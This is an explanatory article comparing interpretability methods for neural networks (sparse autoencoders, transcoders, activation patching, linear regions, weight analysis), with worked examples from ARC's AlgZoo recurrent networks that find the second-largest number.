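# Comparing and combining interpretability methods on one trained neural network

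## Five ways to take a network apart, and what it means to get it right

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants in it, its weights. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector (the bias), applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry, and then repeats the procedure with new matrices. A network with one hidden layer computes

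h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁),  y = W₂h + b₂

where ReLU(x) = max(0, x) turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data, and nobody writes down the procedure that the finished weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that procedure. The name is fairly recent, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the effort back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn concepts as patterns spread over many units.

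*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides interpretability work into three steps: break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. Much of the difficulty is in the first step, because researchers don't agree on what the parts are. The five methods below each produce a different kind of part. Some researchers have run several of them on the same network, which makes it possible to check whether the resulting accounts match.

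### The parts of a transformer

Language models are transformers, a more elaborate design than the network above. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding matrix gives each token a vector. The model then carries one vector per token through its layers, and each layer adds to it twice. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write this as

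x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running vector is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier parts. Researchers say that parts "read from" and "write to" the stream.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is the one-hidden-layer network described above, and it works on each token separately. Only attention heads move information between tokens. At token t, a head outputs the sum

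Σ_s a(t,s) W_OV x_s

over token t and the tokens before it. The numbers a(t,s) form the attention pattern. They are positive, add up to one, and depend on the stream at both positions through a second matrix, W_QK. So W_QK settles where a head takes information from, and W_OV settles what it passes on. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each part reads it, a step called normalisation. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into one score, a logit, for every possible next token.

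### Why single neurons make poor parts

Early work studied individual neurons, the obvious unit, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they have high activations on several things with no visible connection. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that is active on dog noses, metal poles and maybe boats. Another, in the language model GPT-2 Medium, is active on commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. Studying larger units doesn't help much, because attention heads are polysemantic too, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, and some representations seem to spread over several layers.

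The usual explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the representation of more features than there are dimensions, a feature being some property of the input such as "this text is in French". Suppose each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and reading off one feature also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. This is tolerable because features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, as French is from most texts.

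For example, a network can store two features f₁ and f₂, each independently equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. It can then read f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). Both readouts are correct unless both features are present, in which case the features cancel and both readouts are zero. With p at 1%, this happens on one input in 10,000, and the readout recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A purely linear readout never recovers more than half of the variance, however rare the features are. Similarly, three features fit into a plane with their directions 120° apart. If only one is active, the readouts for the other two are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no readout can distinguish this from an input on which no feature is active.

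Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features at right angles, one per neuron, and rotate the pair by 45°. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original. Superposition depends on the angle between feature directions, and those directions are unknown in a trained network.

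### Reading the weights

Weight analysis is the attempt to explain a network from its parameters, with few or no example inputs. When two matrices are applied in sequence with nothing nonlinear between them, their product describes their combined effect exactly. An attention head's W_OV is already such a product. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U gives a table, W_U W_OV W_E, with an entry for every pair of tokens. Leaving normalisation aside, each entry is the amount by which attention to the first token raises the logit of the second through this head. Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues worked out this algebra in 2021 on tiny transformers with attention heads and no MLPs.

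A single large matrix is hard to read as a grid of numbers, and the singular value decomposition rewrites it as

W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each term takes the part of the input along the direction v_i, multiplies it by σ_i and outputs the result along u_i. If a few of the σ_i are much larger than the rest, the matrix mostly does a few things, and the corresponding singular vectors u_i and v_i are candidates for what they are. Parameter decomposition, a newer, related method, learns to split the weights into simple parts, only a few of which are needed for any one input.

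Weight analysis therefore returns matrices and directions that hold for every input, including untested ones. But weight matrices can't be multiplied together across a nonlinearity, and an MLP has one in the middle. The weights also don't show which inputs occur, so two features that never appear together can still have a large weight between them because their directions overlap with others in use. Shi and colleagues describe work by Olah and colleagues on a one-layer language model in which, for the one feature studied, these accidental weights were as large as the meaningful ones. The effect also appeared in a toy model, where no size threshold could separate the two kinds of weight. Olah's group labelled that report low-confidence, but if it is right, a large weight is weak evidence of a working connection.

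### Sparse autoencoders

If features outnumber neurons, a method should be able to return more directions than there are neurons. Principal component analysis cannot do that. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can. It is a second, much wider network that researchers train on the activations x of one layer of the first. In the standard form that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give, with symbols changed to fit those used here, it computes

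z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁

The entries of z are called latents, and each latent's direction is a column of W_dec. The first term of the loss measures the error in the copy of x. The second, the sum of the absolute values of z, penalizes many or large active latents, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without this penalty, an SAE could copy its input without separating it into parts. But the penalty also shrinks latents that should be active. Later designs avoid this, for instance by keeping only the k largest latents on each input. The average number of active latents per input is called the L0.

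An SAE returns a dictionary of directions and a short list of the ones in use for each input. Training it takes a lot of data, and the dictionary depends on which data is used. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text generally lacked a good latent for refusing a harmful request, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one.

It also leaves a remainder, x − x̂, which is often large. When OpenAI researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent dictionary, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A linear map can predict much of the remainder's size and direction from x, so the dictionary is missing something systematic. A common remedy is to add the remainder back as an "error node", which makes the totals exact but leaves the remainder unexplained.

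Sharkey and colleagues point out a more basic gap. An SAE decomposes activations, which are a mechanism's inputs and outputs, but it does not decompose the mechanism itself.

### Transcoders

Placing one SAE before an MLP and another after it gives two lists of latents, but doesn't explain how the MLP connects them. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a latent for Polish surnames before the MLP activates some latent after it. That experiment can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether there are sentences where the Polish latent is active and the later one is not.

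A transcoder replaces the box. Its formula is the SAE's,

TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

but its target is the MLP's output in place of its own input, so that training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Each latent now has an input direction e (its row of W_enc) and an output direction d (its column of W_dec). The direct contribution of latent i to latent j in a later layer, at the same token, is

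z_i(x) · (d_i · e_j)

The first factor depends on the input, but the second is a fixed number, so weight analysis, which had stopped at the MLP, can continue through it. Multiplying e by the embedding matrix gives a score for each token in the vocabulary without any input text. For one latent in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

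The fixed number is a property of the transcoder, though, and describes the model only as far as the transcoder approximates it well. Shi and colleagues note that the approximation comes with no error bound. Studies disagree about how good it is. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders as good as SAEs or better at a given sparsity. The Gemma Scope team, which released a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, found transcoders strictly worse than SAEs on MLP outputs in all six layers it compared. Differences in tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Both kinds of dictionary take substantial resources to train. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders with 163,840 latents each and reports that training such models can take up to billions of tokens.

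Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extend the idea across layers. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} z^k

Here z^k holds the latents of layer k, each of which is zero unless its input passes a threshold. The loss adds up the squared errors ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² over all layers and includes a sparsity penalty. CLTs give shorter explanations. If a model repeats and strengthens the same signal over seven layers, a CLT can produce one latent where separate transcoders produce a chain of seven. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, the figures were 30 million, 235 and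 21.7%.

To trace a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention pattern and the normalisation at their values on that prompt, and add error nodes for whatever the CLT got wrong. Every remaining connection between latents is then linear, and together they form a graph from input tokens to output logit. Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why a head attended to a particular token. For example, given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but omits that a head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

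### Activation patching and ablation

The methods so far describe a network without disturbing it. Activation patching disturbs it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give this recipe. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but at one chosen place, say the output of one MLP, overwrite the activation with the saved one. Then see how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for every other place of interest. If a_ℓ is the activation at the chosen place and m is a measure of the output, such as the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", the effect is

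m(x_Colosseum with a_ℓ ← a_ℓ(x_Louvre)) − m(x_Colosseum)

Patching can replace anything from the whole residual stream at a token to one neuron, one latent, or a subspace of an activation. Path patching also limits where the change goes, letting it reach only a single later component. Ablation needs no second prompt. It sets the activation to zero, or to its average over a dataset, which removes everything the activation carried at once. Patching alters only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what an experiment can find. Patching with the Louvre prompt can locate parts of the network that deal with the landmark, but not parts that detect that the text is in English, because both prompts are in English.

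The direction of patching also matters. Denoising copies an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with a wrong one, and tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising does the reverse, and tests whether the original activation was necessary. The two can give different results. Suppose a component C is active only when both A and B are. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone breaks the output, so noising finds A and denoising misses it. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds A and noising misses it. Something like this second case occurs in real transformers, where backup heads take over when another head fails. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss from ablating a head, which made that head look correspondingly less important than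 it was.

Patching returns a number for each place and pair of prompts. It requires no training and no data beyond the prompts, and its results apply only to those prompts. A sweep that changes one place at a time can also miss effects that depend on several places together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this for an idealised case, with affine connections between the places and interactions of up to third degree. Patching one place at a time could not detect 30.0% of the dimensions of that class of functions with two places, and 71.4% with five. Patching shows where something happens, but the experimenter still has to work out what happens there.

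### Linear regions

The last method takes the nonlinearity as its starting point. On any given input, each ReLU neuron is either on, and passes its value through, or off, and outputs zero. Fix the pattern of on and off and nothing nonlinear remains. Let D_r be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on in pattern r and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Then the one-hidden-layer network from the beginning becomes

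f(x) = W₂D_r(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = A_r x + b_r

with A_r = W₂D_rW₁ and b_r = W₂D_r b₁ + b₂. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, or polytope, and A_r is the network's Jacobian, its matrix of first derivatives, everywhere inside it. The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has three regions: it is 0 below zero, x between zero and one, and 1 above that. Two neurons allow four patterns of on and off, but here the second is never on without the first. At a boundary the two neighbouring maps give the same output, as *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes, because the network as a whole is continuous.

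Deeper networks work the same way, with boundaries that bend where they cross those of earlier layers. Black and colleagues proposed these regions as basic units because they avoid a problem with directions. Multiplying an activation vector by ten keeps its direction the same but may switch later neurons on or off, which cannot happen within one region. The classification may change too, as it did from cougar to cheetah in their experiment.

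For a ReLU network, this description is exact. It requires no data except an input to identify the region. Its weakness is that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) enumerates a network's regions, but only inside a bounded set of inputs that the user supplies. Even a complete list would explain little until somebody grouped the regions by what they have in common. Many language models use smooth functions such as GELU instead of ReLU, and these have no exact regions, only soft ones in which the output blends many affine maps. Attention does not fit this description either, because a head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

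### Four standards of faithfulness

A latent with a clear label may still describe the network badly. There are four ways to check how well it describes the network, and they are easy to confuse because people use the word "faithful" for nearly all of them.

Reconstruction error, the squared distance between x and x̂, is the easiest measure to compute. It is usually given as a fraction of the variance of x. It weights all variance equally, though some of it may matter less to the network's output. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that had a group of 593 latents around one high-variance direction, even though ablating that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. A dictionary trained to preserve both outputs and later activations used two latents for that direction.

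An explanation is behaviourally faithful if, run in place of the network, it gives nearly the same outputs. Researchers splice the reconstruction into the model and measure the rise in prediction loss, the divergence between the two output distributions, or how often the top token agrees. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP of the 18-layer model with the largest CLT, the top token agreed on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easy ones on which the original was more than 80% confident. Adding the error nodes and freezing the attention makes agreement on a given prompt perfect by construction, so that agreement is not evidence for the explanation.

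A causal test changes one part of the network and checks whether the effect matches the explanation's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents in the model and compared the effect on other latents with the influence their graphs had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72.

Mechanistic faithfulness is the most demanding of the four. It requires the explanation to reach the output by the same steps as the network, so that each change made to the explanation matches a change to the network. A single causal test samples this property at one point. The first two standards do not touch it at all, as a chain of three copies makes clear. Let a network take a positive number x and compute

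u = x, then v = u, then y = v

and let the explanation be

u = x, then v = x, then y = v

The explanation gives the correct values of u, v and y on every input, so its reconstruction error is zero and its behaviour is identical to the network's. It also passes a causal test, because setting v to zero gives y = 0 in both. But when u is set to zero with x = 3, the network outputs 0 and the explanation outputs 3. The explanation has the wrong connections between variables, and comparing the two without intervening could not have shown this.

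A CLT can make this mistake because its latents can skip layers. Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In transcoders fitted to each layer separately, latents for Copenhagen activated one for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT moved all the Copenhagen latents to layer 1 and no longer showed this exchange. If the model does work by that exchange, the CLT is unfaithful there, however well it matches the model's outputs. More generally, when Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the frozen, error-corrected replacement and the real model in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The discrepancies compounded over the layers after that, and the size of the effects became inaccurate faster than their direction.

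A valid decomposition must also be stable when the method is rerun on the same frozen model from a different random starting point, because the model's mechanism has not changed. If two dictionaries trained this way disagree but score equally well, we cannot tell from the scores which of them, if either, found the mechanism. This happens even among dictionaries trained directly to preserve the model's outputs. Shi and colleagues also report a control experiment in which SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random initial values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

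## Tiny recurrent networks that find the second-largest number

The five methods are easiest to compare on a network small enough to solve by hand. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a set of trained networks meant as test cases for understanding a network completely. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and were all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into a model with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

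These models have to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read the list one number at a time, apply the same weights at every step, and carry a hidden state h from each step to the next. For n numbers x₀, …, x_{n−1} and d hidden neurons,

h₀ = 0

h_{t+1} = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t)

logits = W_oh h_n

The network's answer is the position with the largest logit. The network has no biases, so with d neurons and n input numbers, its three matrices hold d² + d + nd parameters. This is 10 parameters for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for sixteen neurons and ten numbers. The test inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

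### One hand-built network, described five ways

With only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. After studying a trained 10-parameter model, ARC wrote down weights that get this right every time:

W_hi = (1, −1), W_hh = ((−1, 1), (1, −1)), W_oh = ((1, −1), (−1, 1))

Each inner bracket is a row of the matrix. The rest is arithmetic.

Start with the weights. After the first number, h₁ = (ReLU(x₀), ReLU(−x₀)). At most one entry is nonzero, and the first minus the second is always x₀. Both rows of W_hh use only that difference, so W_hh h₁ = (−x₀, x₀). Adding W_hi x₁ = (x₁, −x₁) and applying the ReLU gives

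h₂ = (ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁))

and the logits are (x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁). Position 0 wins exactly when x₀ is smaller. Weight analysis gets past the ReLU here only because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a for every a, and the weights happen to take that difference at both steps.

Ignoring ties, x₀ is positive or negative and x₁ is above or below x₀, which gives four patterns of neurons being on or off. When x₀ is positive and x₁ is larger, the first neuron is on at both steps, and multiplying the matrices gives the Jacobian A = ((−1, 1), (1, −1)). The other three patterns give the same A, so the output is A times the input in all four linear regions. Someone who saw only the list of maps would conclude that the ReLUs do nothing, and it is true that they have no effect on the output.

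An SAE trained on h₁ would receive points on two half-lines, (x₀, 0) for positive x₀ and (0, −x₀) for negative x₀. Two latents, one per neuron, can reconstruct these points perfectly with at most one active at a time. One latent can't, because its reconstructions all lie on one straight line and the half-lines are at right angles. The dictionary would therefore have one feature for how far x₀ is above zero and another for how far it is below. This describes the activations well, but the network uses the pair as a single signed number. Adding 1 to both entries of h₁ makes both latents active, which never happens on a real input, yet the output doesn't change. The same is true of x₁ − x₀ in h₂.

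A transcoder could replace the whole network, from the two inputs to the two logits. Some transcoders have a skip connection, a matrix that multiplies the input and adds the result directly to the output. If the skip matrix is A and every latent is zero, the training error and sparsity penalty are both zero, and the explanation is behaviourally faithful on every possible input. However, this transcoder contains neither of the network's two ReLU steps, so it has no h₁ to change. Without the skip connection, a transcoder needs at least two latents, and ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁) are sufficient. These match h₂, but the transcoder still lacks the step that splits x₀ in two.

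In a patching example, the input is (1, 3) and the right answer is position 0. The hidden states are h₁ = (1, 0) and h₂ = (2, 0), and the logits are (2, −2). Patching replaces h₁ with its value from a run on (5, 1), which is (5, 0). The second step then gives ReLU(−5 + 3, 5 − 3) = (0, 2), the logits become (−2, 2), and the answer flips to position 1. This is the right answer for the input (5, 3), as expected if h₁ carries x₀. With (2, 1) as the donor, the logits only move to (1, −1) and the answer doesn't change. An experimenter who recorded only whether the answer flipped would find that h₁ matters with the first donor but not with the second.

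All five accounts are right about the output, but only the weights were enough to work out all the others.

### Ten trained parameters and six regions

The trained 10-parameter model is messier. It is wrong on about 1 input in 13,000, and ARC aimed to deduce that error rate from the weights.

Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves a ReLU network unchanged. ARC used this to rescale the trained model until W_hi was (1, −1), as in the hand-built one. The recurrent matrix then has the form

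W_hh = ((−p, q), (r, −s))

with p and s between 0 and 1, and q and r at least 1. In the hand-built model all four equal 1.

Suppose x₀ is positive. At the second step, the first neuron is on when x₁ > p x₀ and the second is on when x₁ < r x₀. In the hand-built model they switch at the same line, x₁ = x₀, but in the trained model both are on in a wedge around that line. The trained model therefore has three regions for positive x₀ and, by the same reasoning, three more for negative x₀.

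Let Δ be the logit of position 1 minus the logit of position 0, which should be positive when x₀ > x₁. ARC showed that Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ in every region, with both coefficients positive. Outside the wedges the sign of Δ is always right. Inside them it depends on how close a₀ and a₁ are. For positive x₀, write A and B for the amounts by which one unit of the first and second neuron lowers and raises Δ. Then in the wedge

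Δ = A(p x₀ − x₁) + B(r x₀ − x₁)

and the two coefficients are equal exactly when A(1 − p) = B(r − 1). Neither neuron compares the two numbers correctly, but training has made their errors nearly cancel. ARC found a₀ and a₁ equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, in both wedges.

Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the total angle between the network's decision boundary and the line x₀ = x₁, divided by a full turn. This gives 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Nobody fitted the explanation to the measured rate, so the match is evidence for it.

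### Scoring an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a model's performance as a "mechanistic estimate", a number deduced from the network's structure without generalising from sample runs. For a model that picks among ten positions, a very crude estimate is 10% accuracy. ARC scores estimates in two ways, and a good estimate must score better than this crude one.

One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is by its mean squared error for a given amount of compute. Running a model of accuracy p on N random inputs gives an estimate of p with an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. A mechanistic estimate should do at least as well with the same compute. For the 10-parameter model it does far better, since a handful of operations replaces tens of thousands of samples. A single estimate can be close by luck, so the comparison has to average over several models. ARC produces these with little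 compute by adding noise to the weights of one model.

The other score is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced in 2024. It measures in bits how surprising a fact remains once someone has explained it, and charges for the explanation too:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The worked example is a logic circuit with 8 inputs that looks random but outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin flip, or 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit of explanation. An OR outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, and the total to 107. One half of the circuit is also the gate-by-gate negation of the other half. Checking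 this pattern and the OR takes 23 bits. Because a statement or its negation is always true, no surprise is left, and the total is 23 bits.

ARC counts a total of about 40 bits for the 10-parameter network. Checking the signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four entries of W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value, takes 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in the four outer regions takes 4 bits, and checking the near-equality in each of the two wedges takes 11. Rescaling and deduction add no bits because they would work for any weights.

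ARC calls an understanding "full" when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. It thinks a total of 40 bits is plausibly low enough, because training probably had to make the coefficients in the wedges nearly equal. The argument is reasonable, but the amount of optimisation is a guess, so the claim of full understanding is less exact than the 40-bit figure makes it look.

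Surprise accounting also allows explanations that are not proofs. ARC developed it alongside work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer that finds the largest of several numbers. Their shorter proofs gave looser bounds. A proof has to allow for the worst case of every interaction between parts of the network, including accidental ones, and these allowances add up. ARC instead assumes that parts don't interact unless somebody has pointed out that they do. On the same transformer, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds. However, a later discovery can overturn such an estimate, which cannot happen to a proof.

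### Why nobody can check every region of a larger network

The analysis of the 10-parameter model went through its regions one by one, and depth quickly makes that impossible. Consider a layer that computes

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

Between 0 and 1, the function T goes up to 1 and back down, so it has two linear pieces and almost every output comes from two different inputs. Applying T a second time therefore repeats both of its pieces on each half of the interval, making four, and k applications make 2ᵏ. Ten layers with 20 neurons in total give 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons can cut a line into at most 21. An RNN adds a layer for each number it reads, so after ten numbers the 432-parameter model has ten layers of sixteen neurons, or 160 units that can be on or off.

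Surprise accounting gives a rough limit on the length of an explanation. At 32 bits per parameter, the 432-parameter model takes up 13,824 bits, so an explanation that uses even one bit for each of 14,000 regions is longer than a plain list of the weights.

The number of linear regions in a network depends on how "linear region" is defined. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in the literature that can give different counts. Their six-neuron example has 7, 5, 4 or 3 regions depending on the definition. The hand-built network has nine if every pattern of on and off neurons counts, including patterns that occur only at ties. It has four if these thin regions are excluded, and one if regions where the network computes the same linear function are counted together.

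Stargalla and colleagues showed that, for networks with one hidden layer, a fast algorithm can determine whether there is more than one region. Finding the exact number is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and this holds under all six definitions. With two or more hidden layers, even determining whether there is more than one region is NP-hard, and no fast algorithm can get within an exponential factor of the true number unless standard assumptions about computation are wrong. These worst-case results rule out an efficient method that works for every network, but a particular trained network may be easier, and several programs list the regions of small networks or of a bounded part of the input space.

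### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter model finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Even for this model, ARC considered a plain region-by-region check too computationally demanding. But the weights have several approximate symmetries, so one calculation can cover several regions. ARC produced two estimates, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure than before that this amounts to full understanding, but the analysis led to a hand-built model with 99.99% accuracy.

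For the 432-parameter model, which is right 95.3% of the time on ten numbers, ARC looked for features in the hidden state. Neurons 2 and 4 (counting from 0) receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. Let M_t be the largest of the first t numbers, or zero if they are all negative. The weights of these two neurons are close to whole numbers, and at each step

neuron 2 becomes ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x_t − n₂ − n₄)

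If n₂ + n₄ equals M_t, then neuron 2 becomes M_t and neuron 4 becomes the amount by which x_t exceeds it, if any. Their new sum is M_{t+1}, so the pair keeps a running maximum. On the numbers 2, 5, 3, for example, (n₂, n₄) takes the values (0, 2), (2, 3) and (5, 0).

Three more neurons take input from this pair. Neuron 7 becomes ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x_t), which is how far the latest number falls below the running maximum. Neuron 6 becomes ReLU(n₂ − x_t). Because neuron 2 is one step behind, this is how far the latest number falls below a maximum that leaves out the number before it. Neuron 1 combines neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7, and two terms cancel so that its maximum leaves out the number two steps before the latest. ARC calls these leave-one-out maxima. They are useful for the task because leaving a number out changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the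 second-largest.

ARC built a model by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. That model needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained model has only 16, so the trained model must work at least partly in some other way. Most of the eleven remaining neurons have dense connections that show no such pattern. The formulas for the other five are also approximate, and ARC didn't track how the errors build up. ARC has no estimate of the trained model's 95.3% accuracy that could compete with sampling, and it has made finding one an open challenge.

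ARC argues that this matters for much larger models because language models can easily do these tasks. Anyone who wants to understand a language model fully should therefore first be able to understand a network with a few hundred parameters. This argument applies only to full understanding. A partial account of a large model can still be useful, and ARC knows a fair amount about a model it says it failed to understand fully.

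### What readers found in the 432-parameter model

Several readers took up the challenge. In a comment under ARC's *AlgZoo*, one of them fitted a simple formula to the recurrent input of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, meaning what each receives through W_hh:

a(δ) M_t + b(δ) max(S_t, 0)

Here S_t is the second-largest number so far and δ is the number of steps since the largest one arrived. The coefficients a and b differ between neurons. The fit had an R² of 0.992, falling to about 0.95 on some subsets of the data.

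This agrees with ARC's reading of the weights more closely than it may seem. According to ARC's formulas, neuron 6 receives the maximum of everything except the latest number. This is max(S_t, 0) if the latest number is the largest, and M_t otherwise. So its a and b should be 0 and 1 when δ = 0, and 1 and 0 at every other δ. Neuron 1 should switch likewise at δ = 1, and neuron 7 should never switch. We would therefore expect a good fit for these three neurons from the weights, and the new information is mainly about neuron 8. The reader had only a partial account of how the weights produce the coefficients.

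Another reader, Martin Keane, started with ablation. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, so the eleven unexplained neurons are not redundant. When he set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%.

On these simplified inputs he then combined region analysis with weight analysis. Let D_t be the diagonal matrix that records which neurons are on after t numbers. The effect of the number x_s on the logits is then the product

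W_oh D_n W_hh D_{n−1} ⋯ W_hh D_{s+1} W_hi

which is one column of the Jacobian from the previous section. Keane found that the patterns of on and off become quite stable after a large number arrives, so the same products apply to many inputs. He needed a separate one for each pair of positions of the two largest numbers, and there are 90 such pairs.

The products were simple. When the largest number comes before the second-largest, three singular directions explain 94–98% of the variance in the logits. When it comes after, one direction explains 87–93%. The network seems to handle the two orders differently. ARC's leave-one-out maxima had not shown this difference.

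This is the most complete account of the model so far, but it can't explain the accuracy of 95.3%. The model makes no mistakes on the simplified inputs, so its mistakes on ordinary inputs must come from the other eight numbers, which the analysis sets to zero. A commenter who asked for an estimate of the accuracy added that the correlations would have to come from the weights, not from observation.

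### Exact explanations for one input at a time

The same masked products can explain individual predictions without covering the whole network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) does this for ordinary feed-forward classifiers. For each input, the method computes the affine map of its region, A_r x + b_r. Each feature's contribution to a logit is its value times an entry of A_r, and the contributions and the constant add up to the logit exactly. Popular alternatives such as LIME and SHAP estimate contributions by varying the input, and LIME's results can change from one run to the next.

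They also counted how many regions contained at least one training example, for five datasets and three networks:

| Dataset | Input features | One hidden layer (8 neurons) | Two (8, 4) | Three (16, 8, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 12 | 17 | 35 |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 26 | 33 | 52 |
| Phone motion sensors | 6 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 |
| Spam e-mail | 57 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 |

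The three-layer network is wider as well as deeper, so depth alone doesn't explain the jump in the last column. The numbers are still manageable. Three layers with 28 neurons in total allow up to 268 million on/off patterns, but the diabetes data's roughly 200,000 training examples produced only 1,456 of them.

The regions are more helpful when more examples share each one. In the one-layer diabetes network, two regions hold 88% of the test examples, and a person could read both maps. In the three-layer spam network, there are fewer than two training examples per region on average, and of the 507 regions that test examples fell into, 235 had no training examples. Almost every e-mail therefore has a separate explanation, which is exact but of little help in understanding other e-mails.

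An exact map can also be used to calculate how a logit would change if, for example, one feature were slightly larger, as long as the input stays in its region. To estimate how far an input can move before leaving its region, Barua and colleagues divide each neuron's input by the length of its weight vector and take the smallest result over all neurons. For the Iris data, the median distance was 0.145 with two hidden layers and 0.109 with three. The formula is correct for the first layer, but for later layers it measures distance in the previous layer's activations, not in the network's input, so these figures are not reliable safe ranges for changing a feature.

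The method reproduces every prediction, but this is not evidence that anyone has understood the network. The method repeats the network's own arithmetic, so it would do the same for any ReLU network.

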